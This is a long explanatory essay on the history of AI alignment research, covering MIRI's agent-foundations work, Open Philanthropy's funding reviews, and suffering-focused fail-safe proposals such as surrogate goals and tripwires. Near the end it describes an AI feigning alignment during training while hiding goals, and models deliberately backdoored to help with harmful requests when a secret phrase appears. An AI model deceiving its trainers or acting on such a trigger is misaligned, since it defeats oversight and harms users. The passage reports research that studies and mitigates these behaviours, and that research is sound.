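Some of the problems arise because an AI is part of the world it reasons about. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. His predictor is outside the environment and receives one bit of information from it at a time. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it is predicting, and nobody had defined ideal prediction for an agent in that position. Its goals also have to keep their meaning when its model of the world changes. If its programmers define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, it still has to recognise diamond after adopting a model of physics that may not mention atoms.

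Decision theory was on the list because an agent has to compare the action it will take with actions it won't take. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy is certain to make the same move as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way to work out what each action would lead to while accounting for such logical connections, including those between programs that are only nearly identical.

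Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. A person may have the complete design of a machine and still be unable to say which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because working out the answer takes too long. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this, because it assumes a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

The plan also covered corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. This includes the shutdown problem, which Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had discussed in 2013. The last group of problems concerned learning what people value, such as how an AI could notice what its training examples leave open and ask about it.

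### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The remaining topic was Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had emphasised how hard such agents are to predict. An AI building a smarter successor can't check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor reasons.

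Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. To conclude that the successor itself is safe, it also needs to know, for every action the successor might take, that

if S proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

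Most people who use S believe this, since it only means that everything S proves is true. But the agent has to prove it inside S.

Write □P for "S proves P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. The proof requires three standard properties of provability and a sentence that refers to itself, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if S proves L, then P", and suppose that S proves □P → P. S can then reason as follows:

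1. If S proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent. It can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Putting these together, it proves P. Therefore □L → □P.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
4. Having proved L, S can prove □L, and step 2 then gives P.

So S can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P anyway. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. When P is the claim that one of the successor's actions is safe, the agent can trust the successor about that action only if it can prove the action safe itself. It would have to do this for every action, which it can't do for a smarter successor.

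The agent could give its successor a weaker system that S can prove sound, but the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one. If the first system is ten levels above the weakest usable one, the chain ends after ten generations, whereas Yudkowsky had a billion rewrites in mind in 2013.

The mathematician Nik Weaver took part in a MIRI workshop on this subject. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine whose assistant searches for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement that would allow the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant uses S correctly, but it can't infer from this that the statement is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

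One could let the machine act on a proof that the statement is provable. Weaver showed that this solves some cases but not others. For example, S can prove that, for each number n, it can prove that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. It still can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would establish its own consistency. If the machine's permission to act depends on a statement about all numbers, it may therefore know that every case is provable and still be unable to act.

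Weaver proposed adding a notion of assertibility, which applies to a statement when there is a perfect justification for asserting it. A system with his axioms can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. The machine's builders would have to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

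Soares and Fallenstein began with logic because engineers use it where they need very high reliability, though they didn't expect practical AI to make all its decisions by formal proof. They reported that many of the same obstacles appeared in early probabilistic logics. The problem also matters less if an AI doesn't have to approve successors. An AI whose learning procedure stays fixed while its knowledge grows may become very capable without having to do so.

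### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of this research. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned systems that reason about computations like their own.

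Each of the first four papers went to two of the four technical advisers, who were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research agenda would matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

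They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work they might fund. They called the second judgement particularly tentative. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

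The outside academics' role was to help judge MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers judged the work's relevance. Among them, Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who helped decide on the grant, had already disputed parts of MIRI's approach in the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky. Their doubts were well informed, but we shouldn't count them as independent of the doubts they raised in 2013.

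MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss it. If that was right, the poor reviews are little evidence of how much progress MIRI had made, but Open Philanthropy did not see a better way to assess it.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI (2016) described this as its largest grant to date, and it came to about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

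Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant despite finding its research unconvincing, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, as hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, since MIRI was less likely than most other groups to get money from traditional sources. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring new people into the field without drawing many away from top AI laboratories, and thought that somebody should specialise in how standard approaches might fail. The grant was also partly a reward for earlier work, as MIRI had written at length about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, and partly compensation for the staff time that the review had taken up.

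So neglectedness supported the grant, but only as a multiplier on a small chance of success. MIRI's isolation also had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. It also worried that MIRI had very little practical experience with machine learning.

MIRI had already begun to change this. According to its *New paper* (2016), MIRI would now spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate this work more highly, but noted that MIRI might have less of a comparative advantage in it. This was awkward for a specialist organisation, because MIRI's work overlapped more with what other researchers could do as it moved closer to the AI that others were building.

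### Dewey's assessment and MIRI's replies

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this research. None of these arguments seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he used a simple one instead.

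Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its builders will make many design mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. The safest course is therefore to understand how an AI should reason before building one. Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science. Such research starts from dissatisfaction with a missing explanation, and it has often led to important discoveries that nobody could have predicted. His examples included Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing.

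He agreed with much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he knew of no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI to fix a problem in a real system or to design one that avoided it. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the closest precedents, and they didn't seem to have helped in this way, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Any practical approximation might also be too inefficient to use, or might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The concepts MIRI chose might also be the wrong ones for describing the AI that people would build.

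Dewey also thought that if MIRI's research were promising basic science, it would have won more supporters among AI researchers. He took seriously the explanation that MIRI's style and distance from academia had put them off, because its work on decision theory had few advocates among professional philosophers, even though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy. But he didn't think this was enough to explain the AI researchers' response, because most of the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and researchers elsewhere had taken up other ideas from MIRI, such as corrigibility.

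His main alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. It suited existing methods, and he was about 75% confident that this general kind of research was more promising than MIRI's. He expected that a system trained this way could get by with an imperfect understanding of human preferences. Even a vague understanding is enough to know that people don't want to be killed, and a cautious system could ask when it was unsure.

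Dewey gave a roughly 25% chance that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI. After also accounting for its shortage of supporters, he gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Since they would do other research, he cut this to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. He didn't go much lower because MIRI's staff had thought carefully about AI risk for years and were far more optimistic than he was.

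A 10% chance of being very helpful can justify a lot of work in an uncrowded field. Dewey agreed that other researchers and funders were especially likely to neglect MIRI's theory. But he expected most of the value of safety grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and the theory did little to increase that number. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

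Soares replied that Dewey's summary was decent but made MIRI sound too worried about small errors. He didn't expect a safe AI to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety. He was worried about choices that look small early but make all later work harder. For example, the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this is still a major source of security flaws. He also thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely just get stuck, either because the AI didn't work or because it was obviously misaligned and nobody knew how to fix it.

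Soares cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents. Probability theory helps engineers justify and design methods that only approximate it, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same way. He suggested that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using.

Dewey then asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. MIRI answered that it had many predictable failures in mind, such as a goal that matches what people want until the AI becomes very capable. But it said there was seldom a simple link between one open problem and one failure, and that better general understanding should help with many failures at once. Basic science often works this way, but it makes the claim hard to check. If no particular failure depends on a particular theorem, engineers who fix a failure without the theorem haven't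 shown the theory was unnecessary.

A few months later, the funding more than doubled. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The main reason for the grant was an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, the result that MIRI had been unable to show to outsiders the year before. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

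Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but it was now much more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One excellent reviewer is enough to support such a modest claim. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of these grants, lists another grant to MIRI of about $2.65 million over two years.

### MIRI moves away from theory

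MIRI's own confidence fell before its funding did. In November 2018, Soares explained that MIRI had started several new lines of research the year before and would keep most of the results private by default. One aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, with a foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. This would have addressed Dewey's worry that the theory didn't fit the systems people were building, but only by changing those systems.

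In December 2020, MIRI reported that these new lines of research had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. It didn't say this about agent foundations, which had continued alongside them. Because the failed work was mostly private, outsiders couldn't learn much from it about what goes wrong in trying to build AI on a more transparent basis.

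In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein expected solutions to their research problems to help whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. By January 2024, MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to stop the race to build such AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

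### Formal theory after MIRI

Other people have kept working on agents that trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proofs, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning. In the paper's simplest result, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies what it will do in every situation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, so it keeps its decision procedure.

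Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single choice never has to trust a later version of itself. They then consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. Their proof has to assume that the agent never fails to coordinate with its other decisions, which is close to assuming that it trusts itself. They also try weaker assumptions, but describe all their results as sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

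*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) takes a route closer to the one Weaver considered. An agent may be able to approve its successor by proving that proofs of safety will exist in the future, without proving safety directly. Payor notes that somebody suggested this 13 years earlier.

Academics have come to similar questions from other directions. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. She thinks the idea is worth revisiting because of progress in program verification and language models. Soares and Fallenstein had left verification to others because the field was crowded.

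*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to show how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. Each program searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When a program faces a copy of itself, a proof of cooperation would cause both to cooperate, so "if provable, then true" holds by design. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists if the length limit is high enough, so both programs cooperate. The paper builds on work that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and others published in 2014.

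Better-funded theoretical work now starts from the AI that companies make. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to develop formal explanations of why a trained neural network behaves as it does. It doesn't require complete proofs, which may be infeasible for a large network. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from public, private and philanthropic sources. The project invites researchers from established fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to work on alignment. This is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2013, when he said the problem needed a large and varied research community.

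### Overlooked or unsuited

Others may have left agent foundations almost entirely to MIRI because they failed to see its value, because the problems were too hard, or because the answers would not apply to the AI that people went on to build. Dewey's observation about the philosophers and the positive review of logical induction both support the idea that good work from MIRI could go unrecognised. So does the fact that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. However, he had also collaborated with MIRI, which could explain both his understanding and his optimism.

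The reception of MIRI's other ideas counts against this explanation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI on people's feedback, lists Soares and Fallenstein's agenda among the many earlier works it builds on. Machine learning researchers were evidently willing to take definitions of the problem from MIRI, but they mostly didn't use its mathematics, even though they had access to it.

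Some of the work seems to have been unsuited to safety, and some too hard. Logical induction was an advance on a problem that Soares and Fallenstein had posed, so progress on logical uncertainty was possible. Yet Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted its use for safety, which suggests a poor fit. The problem of trust in successors looks more like one that was too hard, since in 2025 researchers were still proving preliminary results about very simple agents. The advisers' warning about deep learning also looks more relevant now than it did in 2016, because all the leading AI companies have built their models with deep learning. The theory may still be useful for such models, but it now has to succeed under the conditions the advisers thought were worst for it.

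A funder could get better evidence on whether outsiders overlooked the work because it takes so long to understand. If that is the reason, longer study should change their minds. The funder could pay several machine learning researchers to spend six months on agent foundations, pay a similar group to study another kind of alignment theory, and record how each group's opinion of its subject changed. Dewey's 100 hours of study were a small version of this test, without a comparison group, and he remained doubtful.

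Practical use would be more convincing than changed opinions. Dewey expected that if builders lacked an essential piece of theory, at least a few informative failures would probably appear in earlier, weaker systems. Supporters of agent foundations could write down in advance which failures they expect in trained models and which theoretical results would help fix them. If those failures appeared and the results helped, that would be strong evidence that others had missed something, especially if engineers without the theory had already tried to fix the same failures and couldn't.

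Somebody would have to put far more work into the same problems to find out whether they were too hard or the theory was a poor fit. That was impractical when only a handful of people could do the work, but it may become much easier as AI systems get better at proving theorems. The problems were too hard if they remain unsolved after that effort, and the theory was a poor fit if they are solved but nobody who builds AI has a use for the proofs.

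## Fail-safe measures against the worst outcomes

MIRI's theorists wanted to know how an AI could reliably do good. The staff of the Foundational Research Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, cared most about preventing suffering, so they looked for the worst possible failures and ways to make them less likely. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor proposed that the institute look further into fail-safe measures, which make the outcome less terrible if people lose control of an AI. The first version had the subtitle *Why "fail-safe" measures might be our top intervention*.

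Until then, the institute had mostly asked whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for someone who wants to reduce suffering. Gloor thought it had focused too much on this question. AI safety covers so many activities that an organisation can choose the ones that serve its own aim and leave the rest to others.

### Gloor's case

Gloor began by claiming that AI failures would differ enormously in how much suffering they caused. One AI might kill everyone and then run only machines that feel nothing, while another might fill the galaxy with minds that suffer. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in the Earth's history. It cited an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those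 minds suffered severely, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times today's human population.

An uncontrolled AI could cause suffering without wanting to. Gloor expected most of the suffering to come from things the AI built while pursuing its goals. Its worker programs might learn through something like pain, and its simulations of evolution might be detailed enough to contain minds that feel. How much of this it did would depend on what else it could do with the resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for every atom, so it would devote few resources to simulations. An AI that only wants to protect one paperclip has little other use for a galaxy, and might run any simulation that made the paperclip slightly safer. Gloor thought the second AI could well be worse, although it might also be easier to bargain with.

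Nobody knows whether such programs could suffer. Gloor took the large number of sentient animals as weak evidence that minds that can feel are among the easiest to build. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that programs that suffer would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, and more common if very simple algorithms can suffer.

Gloor also argued that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than reaching the best one, because preventing one kind of disaster requires fewer things to go right. For an AI to bring about a flourishing future, the right people have to build it, and they have to know how to give it values and which values to give it. They may also have to get its decision theory right. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24%.

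This is plausible, but "easier to avoid" can mean either less likely to happen or easier to prevent through research. If 98% of failed AIs would cause no astronomical suffering anyway, the worst outcomes are unlikely, but a funder still can't infer tractability, which is how much a year of research would reduce the remaining 2%. Gloor himself wrote only that fail-safe measures might turn out to be more tractable.

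The work was also neglected, because almost everyone else in the field was aiming for the best outcome. It is still a small specialty. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asks for $400,000, less than a thousandth of the funder bulletin's estimate for all AI safety grants in 2026.

Finally, Gloor believed that people with very different moral views could support fail-safe measures, or at least not object to them. Sotala and Gloor discussed these views in detail. People who give priority to the worst off, people who believe in a right not to suffer needlessly, and classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, all consider astronomical suffering bad. But a classical utilitarian might accept it in exchange for an even larger amount of happiness, whereas someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture would not. Sotala and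 Gloor therefore recommended measures that reduce the risk of suffering without raising the risk of extinction. People who hold these different views can still disagree sharply about how much to spend on preventing such suffering.

### When a fallback is worth funding

Let p be the chance that the main plan for safe AI succeeds, and q the chance that a fallback works if the main plan fails. Count the failure that the fallback would avert as 0 and full success as 1, and let b be the value of the outcome that the fallback secures. The expected value is then

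p + (1 − p)qb

Suppose p is 50% and nobody has a working fallback yet, so q is 0. A donor can spend a million dollars on the main plan and raise p by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.001. Or the donor can spend it on the fallback and raise q by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.5 × 0.01 × b, or 0.005b. The fallback is the better choice if b is more than 0.2, which means the outcome it secures is worth more than a fifth as much as full success, counting the failure it averts as zero.

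In general, if the same money buys an increase of Δp or Δq, the fallback wins when

(1 − p) × b × Δq > (1 − qb) × Δp

The result depends on how likely the main plan is to succeed, because a fallback is useful only if the main plan fails. With the same increases, an optimist who puts p at 90% should prefer the fallback only if its outcome is better than full success. A pessimist who puts p at 10% should prefer it if b is above about 0.11.

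It depends even more on the assumption that a point of q costs a tenth as much as a point of p. If both cost the same and p is 50%, b would have to be above 2 for fallbacks to be the better use of the first million, and even a fallback that secured full success would fall short of that. Gloor's case therefore depends on his claim that the worst outcomes are easier to prevent, because the neglect of fallbacks and the difference between good and bad failures would not be enough without it.

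The choice of the zero point matters too. Suppose human extinction scores 0 and full success scores 100. A share r of failures would bring astronomical suffering, which scores −W, and a working fallback turns those cases into extinction. An average failure without the fallback scores −rW, so

b = rW / (100 + rW)

and b passes a fifth once rW is more than 25. If 2% of failures are of this kind, W has to be above 1,250, which means the worst outcome must be more than 12.5 times as bad as full success is good. Someone who considers it exactly as bad as success is good should fund the fallback only if more than a quarter of failures would turn out that way. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for such suffering would fund it even if r were tiny. Gloor was right that both would welcome a working fallback, but only one of them has much reason to pay for it.

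### Backup goals and dummy goals

One of Gloor's proposals is to give an AI a backup goal. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at the institute and contributed ideas to Gloor's report, pursued this idea, which he called backup utility functions. The designers give the AI the ambitious goal they want it to pursue, criteria for recognising that this goal has gone wrong, and a simpler goal that is less likely to turn out badly. If the ambitious goal has gone wrong by these criteria, the AI switches to the simpler one.

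Gloor expected it to be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to make the switch happen in the right circumstances. Suppose the ambitious goal is faulty half the time, and the criteria catch 60% of faulty goals but also reject 5% of sound ones. If full success is worth 1 and the backup outcome is worth 0.2, replacing faulty goals adds 0.06 and replacing sound ones loses 0.02, for a net gain of 0.04. If the backup outcome is worth less than about 0.08, replacing sound goals loses more than replacing faulty ones adds. And 60% may be optimistic, since designers who misunderstood what they wanted when they wrote the goal could easily make the same mistake in the criteria.

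Choosing the simple goal is also difficult. Sotala and Gloor warned that if an AI had the seemingly obvious goal of reducing suffering, any other superintelligent AIs could force it to do as they wished by creating suffering or threatening to.

Backup goals are easiest to introduce when an AI's builders already worry about losing control of it. For builders who don't, Gloor suggested dummy goals, which researchers would use while developing and testing an AI. A dummy goal has to be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress in general intelligence, and it should lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes very powerful. Using one would require less of careless builders than most safety measures, but someone still has to find a goal that meets these conditions.

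Gloor also wanted safety researchers to concentrate on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. One example was reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to maximise a reward signal. Such an AI might take control of the signal and then, like the AI that protects one paperclip, have plenty of resources left for other things. He added that researchers who work on a dangerous kind of AI must take care not to speed up its development.

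### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are also meant to address extortion. An agent adopts an extra goal that the people it serves don't care about, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten that goal instead. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it and published it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea.

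Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example of a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob has an AI agent that makes some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and costs her the same to carry out. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

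If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales, and one threat in ten ends with Alice carrying it out, the surrogate goal saves him $100 per threat on average and leaves Alice no worse off. Bob also doesn't have to work out whether Alice is likely to threaten him or whether he should give in, as he would if he wanted to pay her in advance to leave him alone. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off.

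The agent has to care about both threats equally. If it cares less about the burning money, Alice will keep threatening to run advertisements. If it cares more, it will give in more often than Bob would like. But if it cares equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could have the agent resist threats of advertisements slightly more firmly, but it would then be too stubborn with someone who didn't know about its surrogate goal.

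Alice also has to believe that the agent really has this goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann named private information as another obstacle, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Another problem arises if the threats differ in more than price. For example, Alice might face a lawsuit over false advertisements but not over burning her own money. If harmless threats are safer to make, Bob may receive more of them and lose the market more often.

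Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. They asked language models 20 times per scenario whether to give in, and compared how often the models gave in to each kind of threat.

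Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples, worked much better. So did splitting the task into three separate steps, in which the model classified whether the threat was a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat if so, and then responded to the translation. The input to the last step gave no indication that the original threat was harmless.

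The three-step method also had the smallest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, because an agent should not go out of its way to protect banknotes from ordinary fires. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by about 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple instruction changed it by more than 10% when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

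These are encouraging results for an instruction that models have probably seldom encountered. But Oesterheld and colleagues tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The target could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat had an obvious harmful counterpart. If Bob could have answered the advertisements with his own campaign, it would be unclear what the agent should do about the burning money. The models also negotiated poorly at first. Some tended never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers told them not to.

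### Baumann's worst-case AI safety

Baumann collected further proposals in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, where he admitted that many of them, perhaps all, might be infeasible. They fall into five areas:

- Redundant layers of safety measures, such as a rule against causing suffering together with a requirement to ask for human approval.
- Tripwires, which shut an AI down if it shows signs of the behaviour most likely to cause s-risks.
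- Adversarial methods, in which one AI looks for situations where another would cause an s-risk, or argues before a human judge that a plan would lead to one.
- Ways to detect and define suffering, and to tell extortion apart from fair trade.
- Benign test environments, which follow the same idea as Gloor's dummy goals.

Baumann thought that redundant measures were probably a bad way to align an AI with human values but might still be good enough to prevent s-risks. If builders block something an AI wants to do, the AI will look for the nearest alternative they haven't blocked, which is unlikely to be what they wanted. But if they only want to prevent the worst outcomes, any alternative that causes much less suffering is good enough.

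Baumann considered the AI's own incentives the central issue. An AI has a reason to remove any rule that gets in the way of its goals, so he wanted the rule to be part of the goals. A penalty for suffering only works reliably if nothing else in the goals can outweigh it. If the AI can always gain more by making more paperclips, no finite penalty is large enough. Baumann therefore thought the approach more promising for an AI that can gain only a limited amount from its other goals.

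An upper limit makes the penalty more reliable, but it conflicts with Gloor's worry about easily satisfied AIs because it leaves the AI with more spare resources if the penalty is missing or faulty. The design that is safest with a working penalty may therefore be among the most dangerous without one, so a specialist would need to know how likely the penalty is to work before recommending the limit.

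The adversarial methods have a similar weakness, because they work best when the AI that looks for faults is more capable than the one it examines, which is hard to achieve when examining the most capable AI in the world. Work on detecting suffering is easier to start. Baumann mentioned a system from Cambridge that assesses pain in sheep, and suggested studying how well existing models recognise suffering in text and images.

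### Near misses

An almost friendly AI may be worse than an indifferent one. An AI that wants only paperclips has no interest in minds. If developers try to make an AI care for people and get a detail wrong, it might fill the universe with miserable people. Sotala and Gloor gave the example of an AI that learns human values from history and gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the risk of improper dreams mattered more than the pain.

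In 2013, Muehlhauser wanted to know how many designs close to a friendly AI would be worse than one that makes paperclips. The answer could change the value of ordinary safety research. Suppose a million dollars of research shifts 0.1 points of probability from indifferent AI to success, and 0.01 points from indifferent AI to these near misses. If indifferent AI has a value of 0, the research does more harm than good when a near miss is more than ten times as bad as success is good.

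Gloor proposed solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress would be less likely to end in one. He suggested comparing methods of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each method failed at its weakest point. Sotala and Gloor still recommended general work on aligning AI, because most people oppose astronomical suffering and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it.

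The objection also applies to some fail-safe measures. An AI that can recognise suffering well enough to avoid it has most of what it needs to cause suffering. If a programming error reversed the sign of its goal, it would seek out the outcomes its makers feared most. Yudkowsky proposed never giving the AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goals would not lead it to anything worse than death.

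Anyone who accepts this should be wary of Baumann's penalty for suffering, because it puts a description of the worst outcomes in the AI's goals. Surrogate goals are better in this respect, because an AI that turned against its makers and tried to bring about the worst outcome under its surrogate goal would only burn money.

### Whether fallbacks weaken the main plan

Yudkowsky feared in 2013 that builders would patch the fault a fallback had revealed and carry on. Having a fallback might also lead them to take more risks from the start. Suppose a fallback has a 20% chance of working after a failure and, if it works, secures half the value of full success. If the chance of full success is 50%, the fallback raises the expected value from 0.50 to 0.55. But if having it makes the builders careless enough to lower that chance to 44%, the expected value falls back to about 0.50.

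How much a fallback weakens AI builders' caution depends on what they would gain from it. They have some reason to relax if it would save their lives, but not if it would only turn astronomical suffering into human extinction, because they would die either way. Gloor's kind of fallback would do only the latter, so it should weaken their caution less than a more ambitious one would.

A fallback can also weaken the main plan by taking people and money away from it. Gloor expected most of the field to keep pursuing the best outcome, and wanted only some people to guard against the worst ones. If these specialists would otherwise have worked on the main plan, it loses their work, a loss already included in the condition for funding a fallback. If they came into the field because they care about suffering, much of their work would not otherwise have gone to the main plan.

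### Testing on failed systems

Fallbacks are hard to test because they have to work on an AI that is already misaligned, and nobody has such an AI as capable as the ones Gloor had in mind. Researchers can instead deliberately create weaker misaligned models, which they call model organisms. Stastny (2025) described one such experiment in *Plan B*, a talk he gave while working at the Center.

Julian Stastny suggested how people might influence a misaligned AI's goals even if they can't align it completely. An AI might pretend to be aligned during training while its hidden goals remained partly undetermined, and training could then affect some of those goals but not all. Some goals are also compatible. For example, an AI that wants paperclips may not mind making red ones, and it may not find it worthwhile to lie about every preference.

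He and his colleagues trained language models to help with harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appeared, then tried to make this behaviour less harmful through further training that didn't include the phrase. Ordinary safety training hardly changed it. After they also taught the models that a useless answer to a harmful request is better than a useful one, the models gave far fewer seriously harmful answers when the phrase appeared. The models stayed about as good at ordinary tasks, but refused harmful requests somewhat less often.

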